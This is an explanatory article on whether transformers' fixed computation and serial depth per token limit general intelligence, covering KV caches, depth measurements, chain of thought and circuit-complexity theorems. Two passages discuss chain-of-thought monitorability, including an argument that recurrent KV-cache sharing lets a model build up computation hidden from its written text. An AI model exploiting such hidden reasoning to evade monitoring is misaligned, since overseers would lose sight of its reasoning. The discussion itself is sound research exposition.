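# Fixed computation per token and memory traffic: do the limits of the transformer stand in the way of general intelligence?

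## How a transformer spends computation and memory on each token

The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced it in 2017. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. To write a paragraph, the model makes a prediction, appends the chosen token to the text, and repeats with the longer text.

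Two features of this procedure have led some people to doubt that transformers can reach general intelligence. The network runs the same limited number of sequential steps for every token, whether the token is a comma or the answer to a hard sum. And when a model generates text, its speed often depends more on how fast the chips can read data from memory than on how fast they calculate. Others reply that running the network repeatedly, adding external memory or changing the design removes these limits or reduces them to a need for more computing resources.

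In this dispute, general intelligence means competence across most of the cognitive tasks people can do, including tasks new to the system. This loose definition sets no required speed or budget, and it doesn't specify whether the system must find its answer in a single run of the network or may use thousands.

### From a token to a prediction

Models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini use the decoder-only form of the transformer, in which each position in the text can draw only on itself and earlier positions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out the steps formally. In the first step, called the embedding, the model turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

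The vectors then go through *L* layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions. For each token *i*, the block multiplies the vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It scores the query of token *i* against the key of every token *j* up to and including *i*:

score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*ₖ

where *d*ₖ is the length of the key. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the block adds up the values in those proportions. One more matrix multiplication follows, and the result goes on top of the vector that was already there. In practice each layer runs several of these attention "heads" side by side.

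The feed-forward block works on each vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, sets the negative numbers to zero, multiplies by a second matrix, and again adds the result to the block's input. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one.

A forward pass is one run of the network from its input to a prediction of the next token. The weights and *L* stay the same from one pass to the next.

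### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Running a model has two phases, which *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes as very different. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens at once. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each step needs the token from the previous step. Prefill keeps the chips busy with arithmetic, but during decode they usually wait for data from memory.

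A naive program would send the whole text through the network again for every new token. The computation needed to generate *n* tokens this way grows with *n*² in the feed-forward blocks and *n*³ in attention, according to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model. Nearly all of this computation is repeated, because no position can draw on later ones, so a new token changes nothing at earlier positions. Programs therefore save the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache, which attention reads for each new token. With the cache, computation grows with *n* in the feed-forward blocks and *n*² in attention, and the network's results stay the same.

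### What "fixed computation per token" can mean

People use the phrase "fixed computation per token" for three different claims, which are true to different degrees: that every token passes through the same number of layers in sequence, that every token takes roughly the same number of arithmetic operations, and that the model cannot use more computation on a harder token.

The claim about layers is the firmest. It concerns serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in a computation that must run one after another, which extra processors cannot shorten. The number of layers measures serial depth only roughly, since each layer contains several steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures it more finely, by breaking the network down into simple operations with at most two inputs each and counting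 the operations along the longest path. By this count, adding up 1,000 numbers takes ten steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on.

For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, their upper bound on depth is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ *T* steps, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. Going from 1,024 tokens to 131,072 raises the bound from 11,522 steps to 11,662. Depth rises with the length of the text because attention has more terms to add up, but only by about one percent for a text 128 times as long.

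The totals depend on the counting rules. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) allow more powerful basic operations and count 1,954 steps for Gemma 3 1B, compared with the 4,490 counted by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. They also found that 12,200 of the steps they counted in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 61 layers, come from a small normalization routine with no learned parameters. They call this a flaw in their measure.

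Comparisons of depth under one set of rules are more useful, and they show slow growth. Sheffield and colleagues found that, across open models, depth rises with roughly the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token. If training budgets keep growing as they have, depth would double every three to four years. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including its 2026 model Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In Google's Gemma family, the bound is higher for the newer model. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic calculator and put the bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B at 21,235 steps for a text of 256,000 tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculator gives 14,856 for Gemma 3 27B at its maximum length.

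The number of operations per token is only roughly constant. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them, so only the active parameters count. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tested their calculator on a design with 91 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active for any one token. It performs about 23 billion operations per token, instead of the 183 billion it would need if all its parameters were active.

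Attention adds operations that increase with the length of the text, because each new token has to be scored against all the earlier ones. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives the ratio of attention's operations to the rest as *T*/8*D* for a typical design, where *T* is the number of tokens and *D* is the length of the vectors. With *D* at about 8,000, attention adds about 1.5 percent at 1,000 tokens, equals everything else at about 64,000, and would be about fifteen times as large at a million. Many current models score only a selection of earlier tokens, which lowers the ratio. A token late in a long document can therefore take many times more operations than one near the start, but the extra operations run in parallel and add almost nothing to the depth.

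Some models can also use more computation on harder tokens. The usual mixture-of-experts router picks a fixed number of experts for every token, so each token gets the same amount of expert computation however difficult it is, as *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a model in which some experts are dummies that return their input unchanged. A token that the router sends to more dummies uses less computation. In a test, the version with dummy experts made better predictions than a standard model with the same average budget. The standard model activated 6 billion parameters for every token, while the version with dummy experts activated between 4.2 and 7.0 billion.

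*Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment that added dummy experts to a finished model and examined its answers to 110 prompts from eleven benchmarks. The model used more computation where it was less certain of the next token. The amount varied within each answer and did not follow the difficulty of the task as a whole. Both methods change only how much work a token gets inside each layer, and every token still goes through the same number of layers.

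### The longest path through three tokens and three layers

An example with a three-layer network and a prompt of three tokens, A, B and C, shows why more text does not mean more depth. A0 is the embedding of token A, A1 is its vector after layer 1, and so on. The table lists what each vector depends on directly.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 3 | A3: from A2 | B3: from A2, B2 | C3: from A2, B2, C2 |
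| After layer 2 | A2: from A1 | B2: from A1, B1 | C2: from A1, B1, C1 |
| After layer 1 | A1: from A0 | B1: from A0, B0 | C1: from A0, B0, C0 |
| Embedding | A0 | B0 | C0 |

The model predicts the next token from C3. C3 depends on B2, which depends on A1, which depends on A0, so this route is three layers long. The route straight down through C2 and C1 to C0 is also three layers long. Ten routes lead from the bottom row to C3, all the same length, because every move to the right also goes up a row. With a fourth token in the prompt, twenty routes would lead to the last vector in the top row, each still three layers long. The longer prompt adds width, meaning more intermediate results to combine, but no depth.

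Later tokens benefit from earlier work. Layer 3 can use B2 when it computes C3, and B2 may already hold something useful, such as which person a pronoun refers to. But C1 cannot use B2, even when the network finished B2 long before token C arrived. No layer at C can use B3, because the keys and values that layer 3 puts in the KV cache come from the output of layer 2. The output of the top layer never enters the cache.

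A model therefore cannot advance an argument by one step per token as it reads a long prompt. If each step takes a layer and needs the result of the previous step, the three-layer network can complete only three steps, wherever they appear in the text. Some chains, such as adding 1,000 numbers, have parallel shortcuts, and a network can go further on those.

Recurrent networks, an older design, instead carry a running state from each token to the next. In a recurrent version of the example, information can go from A1 to B1 to C1 within one layer, so the longest path from A0 to C3 has five steps, and every further token adds one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the depth of a recurrent network on the order of (*L* + *T*) log *D*, compared with *L*(log *T* + log *D*) for a transformer.

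### How an output token adds depth

Suppose the model now uses C3 to pick a token, D, which enters the network at the bottom row as D0. The longest path to the next prediction goes up three layers to C3, through the choice of D to D0, and up three more layers to D3, for a total of six layers. After a model with *L* layers has generated *k* tokens, the longest path has (*k* + 1) × *L* layers. A 61-layer model that has written 1,000 tokens can have about 61,000 layers of computation behind its next token.

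Only generated tokens count towards this. The tokens of a prompt come from outside, and no path through the layers leads into them.

Chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes and then reads back before it answers, uses this route. The model can use more computation on a hard problem by writing more text, even though each token still goes through the same layers. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the theory, concludes that such intermediate steps vastly increase a transformer's power. The theorems behind this conclusion compare transformers with Turing machines, the standard theoretical model of a general-purpose computer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the text to working memory and argues that, in an ordinary transformer, information can get from later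 layers back to earlier ones only through this text. The paper is concerned with safety, and its point is that people can read long reasoning if it has to pass through text.

Each token a model writes passes on only a small amount of information. Gemma 3 1B has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so one choice carries at most 18 bits, while the vector behind that choice has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or more than 18,000 bits. The figure of (*k* + 1) × *L* layers is therefore an upper limit. If the next token would have been the same whatever the upper layers computed, writing it passes on none of their work, so a model gains usable depth only to the extent that its text records intermediate results.

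Some newer designs can also carry results from late in one token's computation to the start of the next token's through the KV cache. A looped transformer sends each token through the same layers several times, and some versions save memory by letting different rounds share space in the cache. MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, describes a case with ten rounds and five cache slots. Round 6 overwrites the slot that round 1 used, so when the next token begins its own round 1, it reads what the previous token had computed by round 6. Computational depth therefore builds up from token to token inside the cache, even if the written text is filler.

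## The view that fixed computation per token rules out general intelligence

A transformer passes every token through the same layers, so it cannot do more computation on a hard token before producing the next one. Some critics conclude that transformers will never reach general intelligence, or will reach it only if their design changes.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He called the reasoning of language models "very, very primitive" because "the amount of computation that is spent per token produced is constant". The total computation for an answer is the size of the network times the number of tokens, whether the question is simple, complicated or impossible to answer. "This is not the way we work," he added, since people spend more time on harder problems. When the interviewer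 asked whether this was a fundamental flaw, LeCun said yes.

In the 2025 blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027*, the programmer Taylor Gordon Lunt argues instead from the number of layers. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96 layers, and Lunt infers that "you can't really solve problems that require more than 96 steps (per token)".

Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. A transformer runs a limited number of sequential steps before it must choose a token, and the number does not rise with the difficulty of the problem.
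2. Some problems need more sequential steps than that, and parallel work cannot replace them.
3. A generally intelligent system has to solve such problems.
4. Writing more tokens does not make up the difference.
5. Therefore a transformer cannot be generally intelligent.

Lunt uses the Collatz sequence as an example of a problem with too many steps for a single pass. The sequence can start from any whole number. Each step halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until the result is 1. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps. Lunt expects a model to complete "23 + 15 =" in a single pass, but not to give the length of the sequence for 27 unless it has memorized the answer.

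The example also shows that the argument is hard to apply to a particular case, because one layer may carry out several moves. The last few binary digits of a number determine which of the next several moves are halvings and which are triplings, so a network with a stored table could make those moves at once, and 111 moves need not take 111 layers. For any fixed number of layers, some longer sequence would presumably still be too long, but nobody can find the limit by comparing 111 with 96.

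### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

The argument depends on the existence of problems that more processors cannot speed up. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case that such problems are common in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They use Sudoku as an example. Ten people could share the work of an easy puzzle, because many of the blanks can be filled in independently. In a hard puzzle each blank depends on others, so nine of the ten would have to wait.

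Their definition comes from the theory of circuits. They count a problem as parallel if a circuit of simple logic gates can solve it with a width that grows no faster than some power of the input's size, and a depth that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of that size. The logarithm grows slowly, only doubling when the input goes from a thousand items to a million. Any problem without such a circuit is inherently serial. They hypothesize that many important tasks, including reasoning, decision making and modelling how things change over time, are inherently serial, so progress on them requires more serial computation.

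One of their cases is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. Mathematicians have proved that this system can carry out any computation, so a general shortcut for predicting the row many steps ahead would also be a shortcut for every other computation. Colliding billiard balls can also simulate a computer, so the argument extends to predicting how objects move. Liu and colleagues also construct particular decision problems and prove that choosing even approximately optimal actions in them is inherently serial.

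The model for all these cases is the circuit value problem, in which the task is to find the output of a diagram of logic gates for a given input. Each gate is trivial to work out once the outputs of the gates that feed it are known. Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time translates efficiently into this one, so a fast parallel method for it would give fast parallel methods for all of them. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this, and Liu and colleagues list it as an assumption.

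They also point to experiments by others. In a simulation of a humanoid body learning to move, a network with 8 layers of width 256 outperformed one with 4 layers of width 4,096. In the board game Hex, programs played better the more they searched ahead during the game, regardless of how much training they had had. On four mathematics benchmarks, one long chain of reasoning from a language model outperformed a majority vote over several short chains with the same total token budget.

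These results support the claim that sequential steps are worth more than parallel ones on some tasks, but they don't show that current models have too few. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their classification concerns the worst case, and that a parallel method may handle most of the instances people meet or give a good enough approximate answer. For example, they class mathematical questions as inherently serial because grade-school word problems resemble the circuit value problem with arithmetic in place of logic. But the classification describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger, and a typical grade-school problem has fewer than ten steps. Some tasks that seem sequential can also be done in parallel, as the example of adding up 1,000 numbers showed.

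It is also unclear whether general intelligence requires solving such problems in a single pass. To get from the first row of Rule 110 to the thousandth, a person works out each row in turn, probably on paper. If general intelligence means competence at what people can do, it requires the ability to carry out a long procedure, and proponents of this view still have to show that a transformer can't do that by writing out the intermediate steps.

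### Cannot, too costly, or will not learn

Critics use these premises to support three different conclusions: that a transformer cannot do some tasks at all, that it can do them only by using too many resources, or that it could do them but will not learn how through training.

Lunt makes the broadest claim of impossibility, writing that superintelligent AI "won't happen at all until we switch architectures". Lunt acknowledges that this rests on intuition from programming with language models, not on proof. Liu and colleagues cite proofs that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve inherently serial problems in general, given the usual assumptions about circuits. Their claim is narrower, however, because it covers only a single pass. In their comparison of methods, an ordinary transformer run once fails on serial problems, while recurrent networks, repeated layers and chain of thought can all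 succeed.

The largest claim about the extra resources needed also comes from Liu and colleagues, who note that a shallow network can often replace a deep one if it is exponentially wider. If each layer removed meant doubling the width, removing thirty layers would make the network about a billion times wider. No one could store or run a network that wide, so the replacement would be impossible in practice.

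A language model can be made to deliberate by generating many answers and keeping the best, but LeCun calls this kind of search "horribly inefficient" because the whole model has to run for every candidate. He would rather have a system hold an internal representation of its answer, use a second network to score it, and adjust the representation step by step to improve the score, turning it into text only at the end. That design also uses many rounds of computation on a hard question, so his objection is to producing text in every round. The interview gives no figures for how much computation his alternative would save.

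The most modest version of this view is also the most recent, and it includes measurements. In *Computational depth is all you need*, an article from the company Q Labs, Vegesna and Dahal (2026) observe that the leading models have about 100 layers, as GPT-3 did six years ago, while laboratories have increased the reasoning that models do at run time by a factor of 10,000. They say depth has not grown at all. Sheffield and colleagues' finer count of steps showed slow growth in open models, but that growth is small compared with a factor of 10,000.

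Vegesna and Dahal consider chain of thought a poor substitute for layers, because each written token carries little of the model's internal state and because human language may not suit the problem. They estimate that a standard transformer trained with 10²⁰ operations uses 1.6 times as much computation as their deeper design needs to predict text equally well, and they project that this ratio will rise to 3.1 at 10²⁶ operations. Savings of that size would be valuable to a company that trains large models, but a competitor could get the same results from a standard transformer by spending about three times as much.

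The claim about learning is the hardest to state precisely. Liu and colleagues argue that a shallow model that needs exponentially many weights to solve a serial problem also needs exponentially many examples to set them. Lunt argues, without citing an experiment, that very wide networks have room to memorize, so training pushes them less toward general rules. Such a network might hold one version of "correlation is not causation" for psychology and another for software testing, without connecting the two.

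Next-token training teaches a model to store information for later tokens in its internal vectors, although other critics say it gives the model no reason to prepare for anything beyond the next token. Later positions read the vectors at earlier positions through attention, so training shapes the earlier vectors to hold information that will help a hundred tokens later. The criticism is stronger when applied to the tokens the model writes. Plain next-token training teaches a model to write what usually comes next, which may not be the text that would best help it solve the problem. Developers now add reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a correct final answer and therefore for writing intermediate text that leads to it.

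Liu and colleagues think recent studies of reinforcement learning suggest that models learn both quick shortcuts and slower, more general methods during pretraining, and fall back on the shortcuts when they have too little computation available. If they are right, some apparent failures to learn would disappear once the model could run for longer.

### The hundred-step comparison with the brain

Cognitive scientists made an argument about the brain forty years ago that bears on LeCun's remark that people do not work this way. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard proposed modelling the mind with large networks of simple units instead of conventional serial programs. The timing of neurons became a standard argument for doing so. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, point out that people can name a picture, or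 decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, so the brain must do these tasks in about a hundred sequential steps, while the best AI programs of the time needed millions. Ballard concluded in *Cortical connections and parallel processing* that the cortex must do a massive amount of work in parallel.

This seems to count against the critics, because if a hundred steps are enough to recognise a face or understand a word, a network of about a hundred layers is not obviously too shallow for such tasks. Neural steps and layers are different units, but they can be roughly converted. *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (Feldman, 1986) gives about 10,000 connections per neuron, and adding 10,000 numbers in pairs takes 14 steps. A hundred neural steps are then about 1,400 of the small operations that Brown-Cohen and colleagues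 counted, and their upper bound for one pass of Gemma 3 27B is more than 11,000. This conversion assumes that neurons only add up their inputs, and real neurons do more. Even so, it gives no reason to think that a transformer has less depth per token than a brain uses to recognise a face.

Feldman called this a rule "for simple behaviors", and the comparison applies only to things people do in about a second, which favours the critics. At the same rate of 200 steps a second, someone who thinks about a problem for an hour goes through about 720,000 steps. The brain can keep going because it is recurrent, meaning that its signals travel in loops and its present activity shapes what it does next, whereas one pass of a transformer ends after a fixed number of steps.

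Recurrence may also matter within the half second. Feldman and colleagues illustrate their approach with the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Their model has 26 units with links running in both directions, and it settles on one reading as compatible units strengthen each other and rivals suppress each other. Some recognition seems to leave little time for such loops, since a single neuron can give most of its information about an image within a few tens of milliseconds. Treves, Rolls and Simmen (1997) analysed a model network of neurons with sideways connections and concluded that it might still retrieve a memory quickly enough.

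But loops don't add depth to a process that stops after a hundred steps. A recurrent network that runs for a hundred steps does the same computation as a hundred-layer network whose layers share the same weights. Sharing weights saves a lot of space and may make general rules easier to learn. The recurrent network gains extra depth only if it continues past the hundredth step and can still use its results so far.

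The brain is a general intelligence that performs fairly few sequential steps in any brief moment and reaches great computational depth by running for a long time. This undercuts the idea that limited depth per pass alone rules out general intelligence. The dispute is then about what a transformer can carry over from one pass to the next.

### The reply that deployed models use many passes

The most direct reply to the argument is that the limit applies to a single pass, and a deployed model runs one pass for every token it writes. LeCun himself says that total computation is proportional to the number of tokens. His conclusion that a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one therefore holds only if both answers are the same length, and chain of thought lets a model write a longer answer to a harder question.

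The Collatz problem shows the difference. A model can write 27, 82, 41, 124, 62 and so on until it reaches 1. No number in the list exceeds 9,232, and the model gets each one by halving the number before it or by tripling that number and adding 1. Writing out the list divides a task that may be too deep for one pass into 111 easy steps and a count. Liu and colleagues accept the point in general. They distinguish an architecture from a model, which is an architecture together with a way of running it, and they hold that a transformer running with chain of thought can solve inherently serial problems. Their evidence that long chains of reasoning beat majority votes also supports this reply.

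Repetition alone is not enough, though. Each round has to build on results that earlier rounds have worked out and passed on. Diffusion models start from random noise and refine an answer over many rounds, but Liu and colleagues prove that if the network is well trained and has constant depth, and the answer has a fixed size, such a model can solve only problems that a constant-depth circuit could solve, even with unlimited rounds.

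Lunt doubts that chain of thought carries enough information from one token to the next, and calls it "a hack". Lunt asks the reader to imagine thinking about a hard problem for ten seconds, writing down one word, and then forgetting everything about the problem except the words written so far. Solving anything deep this way would be extremely hard. The comparison overstates what a transformer loses, because the KV cache preserves much of the earlier internal work along with the words. But the next pass doesn't receive the top layer's output and can't resume where the last pass stopped. In a fairer version, the person would keep detailed notes from each ten seconds but lose the thought they had just reached.

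Supporters and critics of the argument can agree on all of this and still disagree about general intelligence, because two questions remain open. One is how much a model can do in a single pass, which determines how large a step it can take before it has to write something down. The other is whether long runs of passes work in practice or whether, as LeCun also argues, errors build up with every token until the run goes wrong.

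## What the theorems prove about a single forward pass

Since 2019, theorists have studied how much a model can do in a single forward pass by comparing the pass with a circuit of logic gates. Their central result is that one pass can solve only the problems in a class called TC0. Most theorists believe that many step-by-step problems lie outside TC0, but nobody has proved it. The result also concerns texts that grow without limit. At the lengths people use, a fixed number of layers can handle much longer instances of some of these problems than of others.

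### Circuits and the classes TC0, NC1, NC and P

A circuit passes input bits through logic gates, with no loops, to produce an output. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for each input length *n* and ask how size and depth grow with *n*. In all the classes below, size grows no faster than some power of *n*.

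| Class | How depth grows | Gates | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Not at all | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Is there a 0 anywhere in the string? |
| TC0 | Not at all | The same, plus majority gates | Adding up *n* numbers |
| NC1 | In proportion to log *n* | AND and OR with two inputs, and NOT | Composing *n* permutations of five objects |
| NC | As some power of log *n* | As for NC1 | Does a path join two points in a network? |
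| P | As some power of *n* | As for NC1 | What is the output of a given circuit? |

A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Because one gate can take in the whole input, TC0 circuits can compute more than their fixed depth suggests. Adding 1,000 numbers in pairs takes ten steps, but circuits with majority gates can add *n* numbers in a fixed number of steps, however large *n* is. They can also multiply and divide long numbers.

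Each class contains the ones above it in the table. AC0 is smaller than TC0, because AC0 circuits provably cannot compute majority. Nobody has proved that any two of the classes from TC0 down the table differ, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list even whether TC0 equals P as an open question.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates easily into it. If TC0 circuits could solve one NC1-complete problem, they could solve everything in NC1.

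### Parity and nested brackets

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) gave the first proofs of a limit, for two simple tasks. The first task is parity, which asks whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s. Working out a long chain of negations requires parity. The second is matching two kinds of nested brackets, where "([])" is correct and "([)]" is not. Nested brackets are a simple model of grammar, in which phrases sit inside other phrases.

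Hahn's stronger result covers hard attention, a simplification in which each head reads only the highest-scoring position. On a long enough string, one can fix a tenth of the symbols so that the first layer's heads read mostly those symbols, then do the same for the second layer, and so on. The output then depends on only a constant number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. Flipping one of the other unfixed bits changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model gets one of the two strings wrong.

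Real models use soft attention, in which softmax gives some weight to every position. Hahn proved a weaker result for these models. Changing one symbol in a string of length *n* changes the model's final vector by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so the probabilities it gives to "even" and "odd" move closer together as strings get longer.

However, a probability slightly above one half still gives the right answer. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a soft-attention transformer that recognizes parity perfectly at every length. They also used layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each vector, to bring the model's confidence as close to certainty as they liked. Hahn had already warned against reading too much into his results, since for any maximum length, some transformer makes no mistakes up to that length.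 Parity is therefore a poor example of what real transformers cannot do. It lies in TC0, because a circuit that can count the 1s can tell whether their number is even.

### Why one pass stays inside TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove the general limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and each vector in it takes up at most *c* · log₂ *n* bits, where *n* is the number of tokens and *c* is a constant, then TC0 circuits can compute anything the transformer computes in one pass.

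The proof builds the circuit layer by layer and relies on lookup tables. A vector of *c* · log₂ *n* bits can have only *n*ᶜ different values. A circuit can therefore use one gate to detect each value and then combine the detectors into the right output, which takes three levels of gates (NOT, AND and OR) whatever the function is. Let *s* be the number of levels needed to add up *n* numbers, which does not depend on *n*. For each layer of the transformer, the circuit then has to do five things:

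1. Score every pair of positions with a lookup table (3 levels).
2. Add up the scores for each position (*s* levels).
3. Weight each vector by its share of that total, again with a lookup table (3 levels).
4. Add up the weighted vectors (*s* levels).
5. Apply the feed-forward block with a lookup table (3 levels).

All positions and heads are computed in parallel, so they make the circuit wider but no deeper. Each layer takes 9 + 2*s* levels and the embedding takes 3, so a transformer with *L* layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2*s*)*L*. This depth is constant regardless of the length of the text, so the circuit is in TC0.

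The proof works for any scoring rule and any feed-forward function, so it still applies after small changes to the design. But its circuits are far too large to build. For a text of 32,768 tokens, log₂ *n* is 15. A vector in Gemma 3 1B holds more than 18,000 bits, so *c* would have to be above 1,200, and a lookup table would need more than 32,768¹²⁰⁰ entries. A chip needs far fewer gates because it multiplies and adds instead of looking answers up. The theorem is about how depth grows, and we can't use it to predict the text length at which a particular model will fail.

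Other results show that transformers can do nearly everything this limit allows. Merrill and Sabharwal also construct a transformer with 2*d* layers that can compute the output of any threshold circuit of depth *d* described in its prompt. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if their vectors are allowed to get longer as the text does.

### Tracking five shuffled cups

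State tracking means following how a situation changes through a sequence of updates. In the standard example, five cups stand in a row and the prompt lists a series of rearrangements, each one of the 120 permutations of five objects. The task is to give the final order.

The order of the moves matters. Suppose one move swaps the cups in places 1 and 2, and another swaps the cups in places 2 and 3. If the swap of places 1 and 2 comes first, the cup that started in place 1 goes to place 2 and then to place 3, but if it comes second, that cup ends up in place 2. A model therefore can't just count how often each move occurs, as it can for parity.

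In the 1980s the complexity theorist David Barrington proved that this task is NC1-complete. His proof turns a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates into a list of permutations. For the AND of two bits *x* and *y*, the list has four entries built from two permutations *a* and *b*: *a*, *b*, the reverse of *a*, and the reverse of *b*. The entries with *a* take effect only if *x* is 1, and those with *b* only if *y* is 1. If *x* is 0, only *b* and its reverse can take effect, and they cancel. If *y* is 0, *a* and its reverse cancel in the same way. If both bits are 1, the cups end up in a new order, provided that applying *a* then *b* gives a different result from applying *b* then *a*.

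With five cups, one can choose *a* and *b* so that the new order is a permutation of the same kind, which can serve as an entry for the next gate. Each level of the circuit makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ *n* becomes a list of *n*² permutations. With four cups or fewer, this construction fails after a few levels, and TC0 circuits can track the cups.

Therefore, if TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer covered by the theorem can track five cups through lists of every length in one pass. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes this difference as widely believed but unproven.

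Two other problems are complete for classes that contain NC1. Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether a path joins two points in a network, such as whether a chain of known facts leads from a premise to a conclusion. It is complete for the class of problems that a computer can solve with on the order of log *n* bits of working memory. Evaluating a circuit is complete for P. Because the classes are nested, showing that a transformer cannot solve a problem requires a weaker assumption when the problem is complete for a class further out. The result for the cups depends on TC0 being different from NC1, while the result for circuit evaluation only requires TC0 to differ from P, which could still be true if TC0 and NC1 were the same.

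### What the theorem assumes

The theorem lets the number of bits per vector grow slowly with the length of the text. Real models use a fixed number format, which makes them weaker in theory. Floating-point numbers keep only a few leading digits, so adding a small number to a large one may have no effect. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tiny format in which 1 + 8 gives 8, because the format has no 9. In any fixed format, a sum over the text therefore eventually stops changing as more copies of the same number are added.

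Ahvonen and colleagues worked out the consequences for models that combine two transformer stacks and receive no information about token positions. Such a model can recognize texts with exactly five *a*'s, but not texts with more *a*'s than *b*'s. The second task is a majority problem, which TC0 circuits can solve, so these models can't do everything that TC0 circuits can. Unlimited precision would make transformers much stronger, but no chip provides it.

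The bound also depends on the type of attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta list results that place hard-attention transformers in AC0 if each head reads a single position, and soft-attention transformers in TC0 if precision grows as log *n*. A soft-attention head can average over the whole text, and reproducing that average requires threshold gates.

If no rule connects its circuits for different input lengths, a family of circuits can have answers built in, even to problems that no computer can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore prove a second version of their theorem in which one small program generates the circuit for every length. Theorists call such families uniform.

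One limit can be proved without relying on any conjecture. In 1999 the computer scientist Eric Allender proved that TC0 circuits obeying a strict form of uniformity cannot compute the permanent, a sum with one term for each way to pick one entry from every row and column of a square table. David Chiang later showed that log-precision transformers satisfy the strict form, so no such transformer with fixed weights can compute permanents of every size in one pass. People and other computers cannot compute large permanents in practice either, because every known method becomes impractically slow.

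For problems that people can solve, such as tracking cups, the limit still depends on separations that nobody has proved. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, by Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), explains why a proof is far off. The best known results show that a TC0 circuit of depth *d* needs slightly more than *n* wires for certain problems, but reproducing a single attention layer takes at least *n*² wires. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) points to a further obstacle, the natural proofs barrier, a result from the 1990s that rules out the usual methods of proof against TC0 if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

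Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November 2026 that circuits built from addition and multiplication gates need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent. The proofs settle the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, but they do not separate TC0 from NC1 or from P.

### A lower bound that needs no conjecture

In a decoder-only model, no position can use information from later ones. Chen and colleagues used this property, which circuits lack, to avoid the obstacle and prove the first unconditional lower bound on the width of such models with more than one layer.

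*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) illustrates the idea with a simpler result for one layer. It considers questions that take two lookups, such as "Who is the manager of Ana's sister?", when the prompt lists everyone's sister and everyone's manager. Three people stand for parts of the model. Faye knows everyone's manager, Grace knows everyone's sister, and Xavier knows the question. One attention layer lets Faye and Grace each send Xavier a single message of limited length. Faye does not know who Ana's sister is, so her message has to cover everyone's manager.

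For 2,000 people, that list takes about 22,000 bits, more than the roughly 18,000 bits in a Gemma 3 1B vector, so a one-layer model of that width must make mistakes. With a second layer, Xavier could first learn the sister's name and then ask for her manager.

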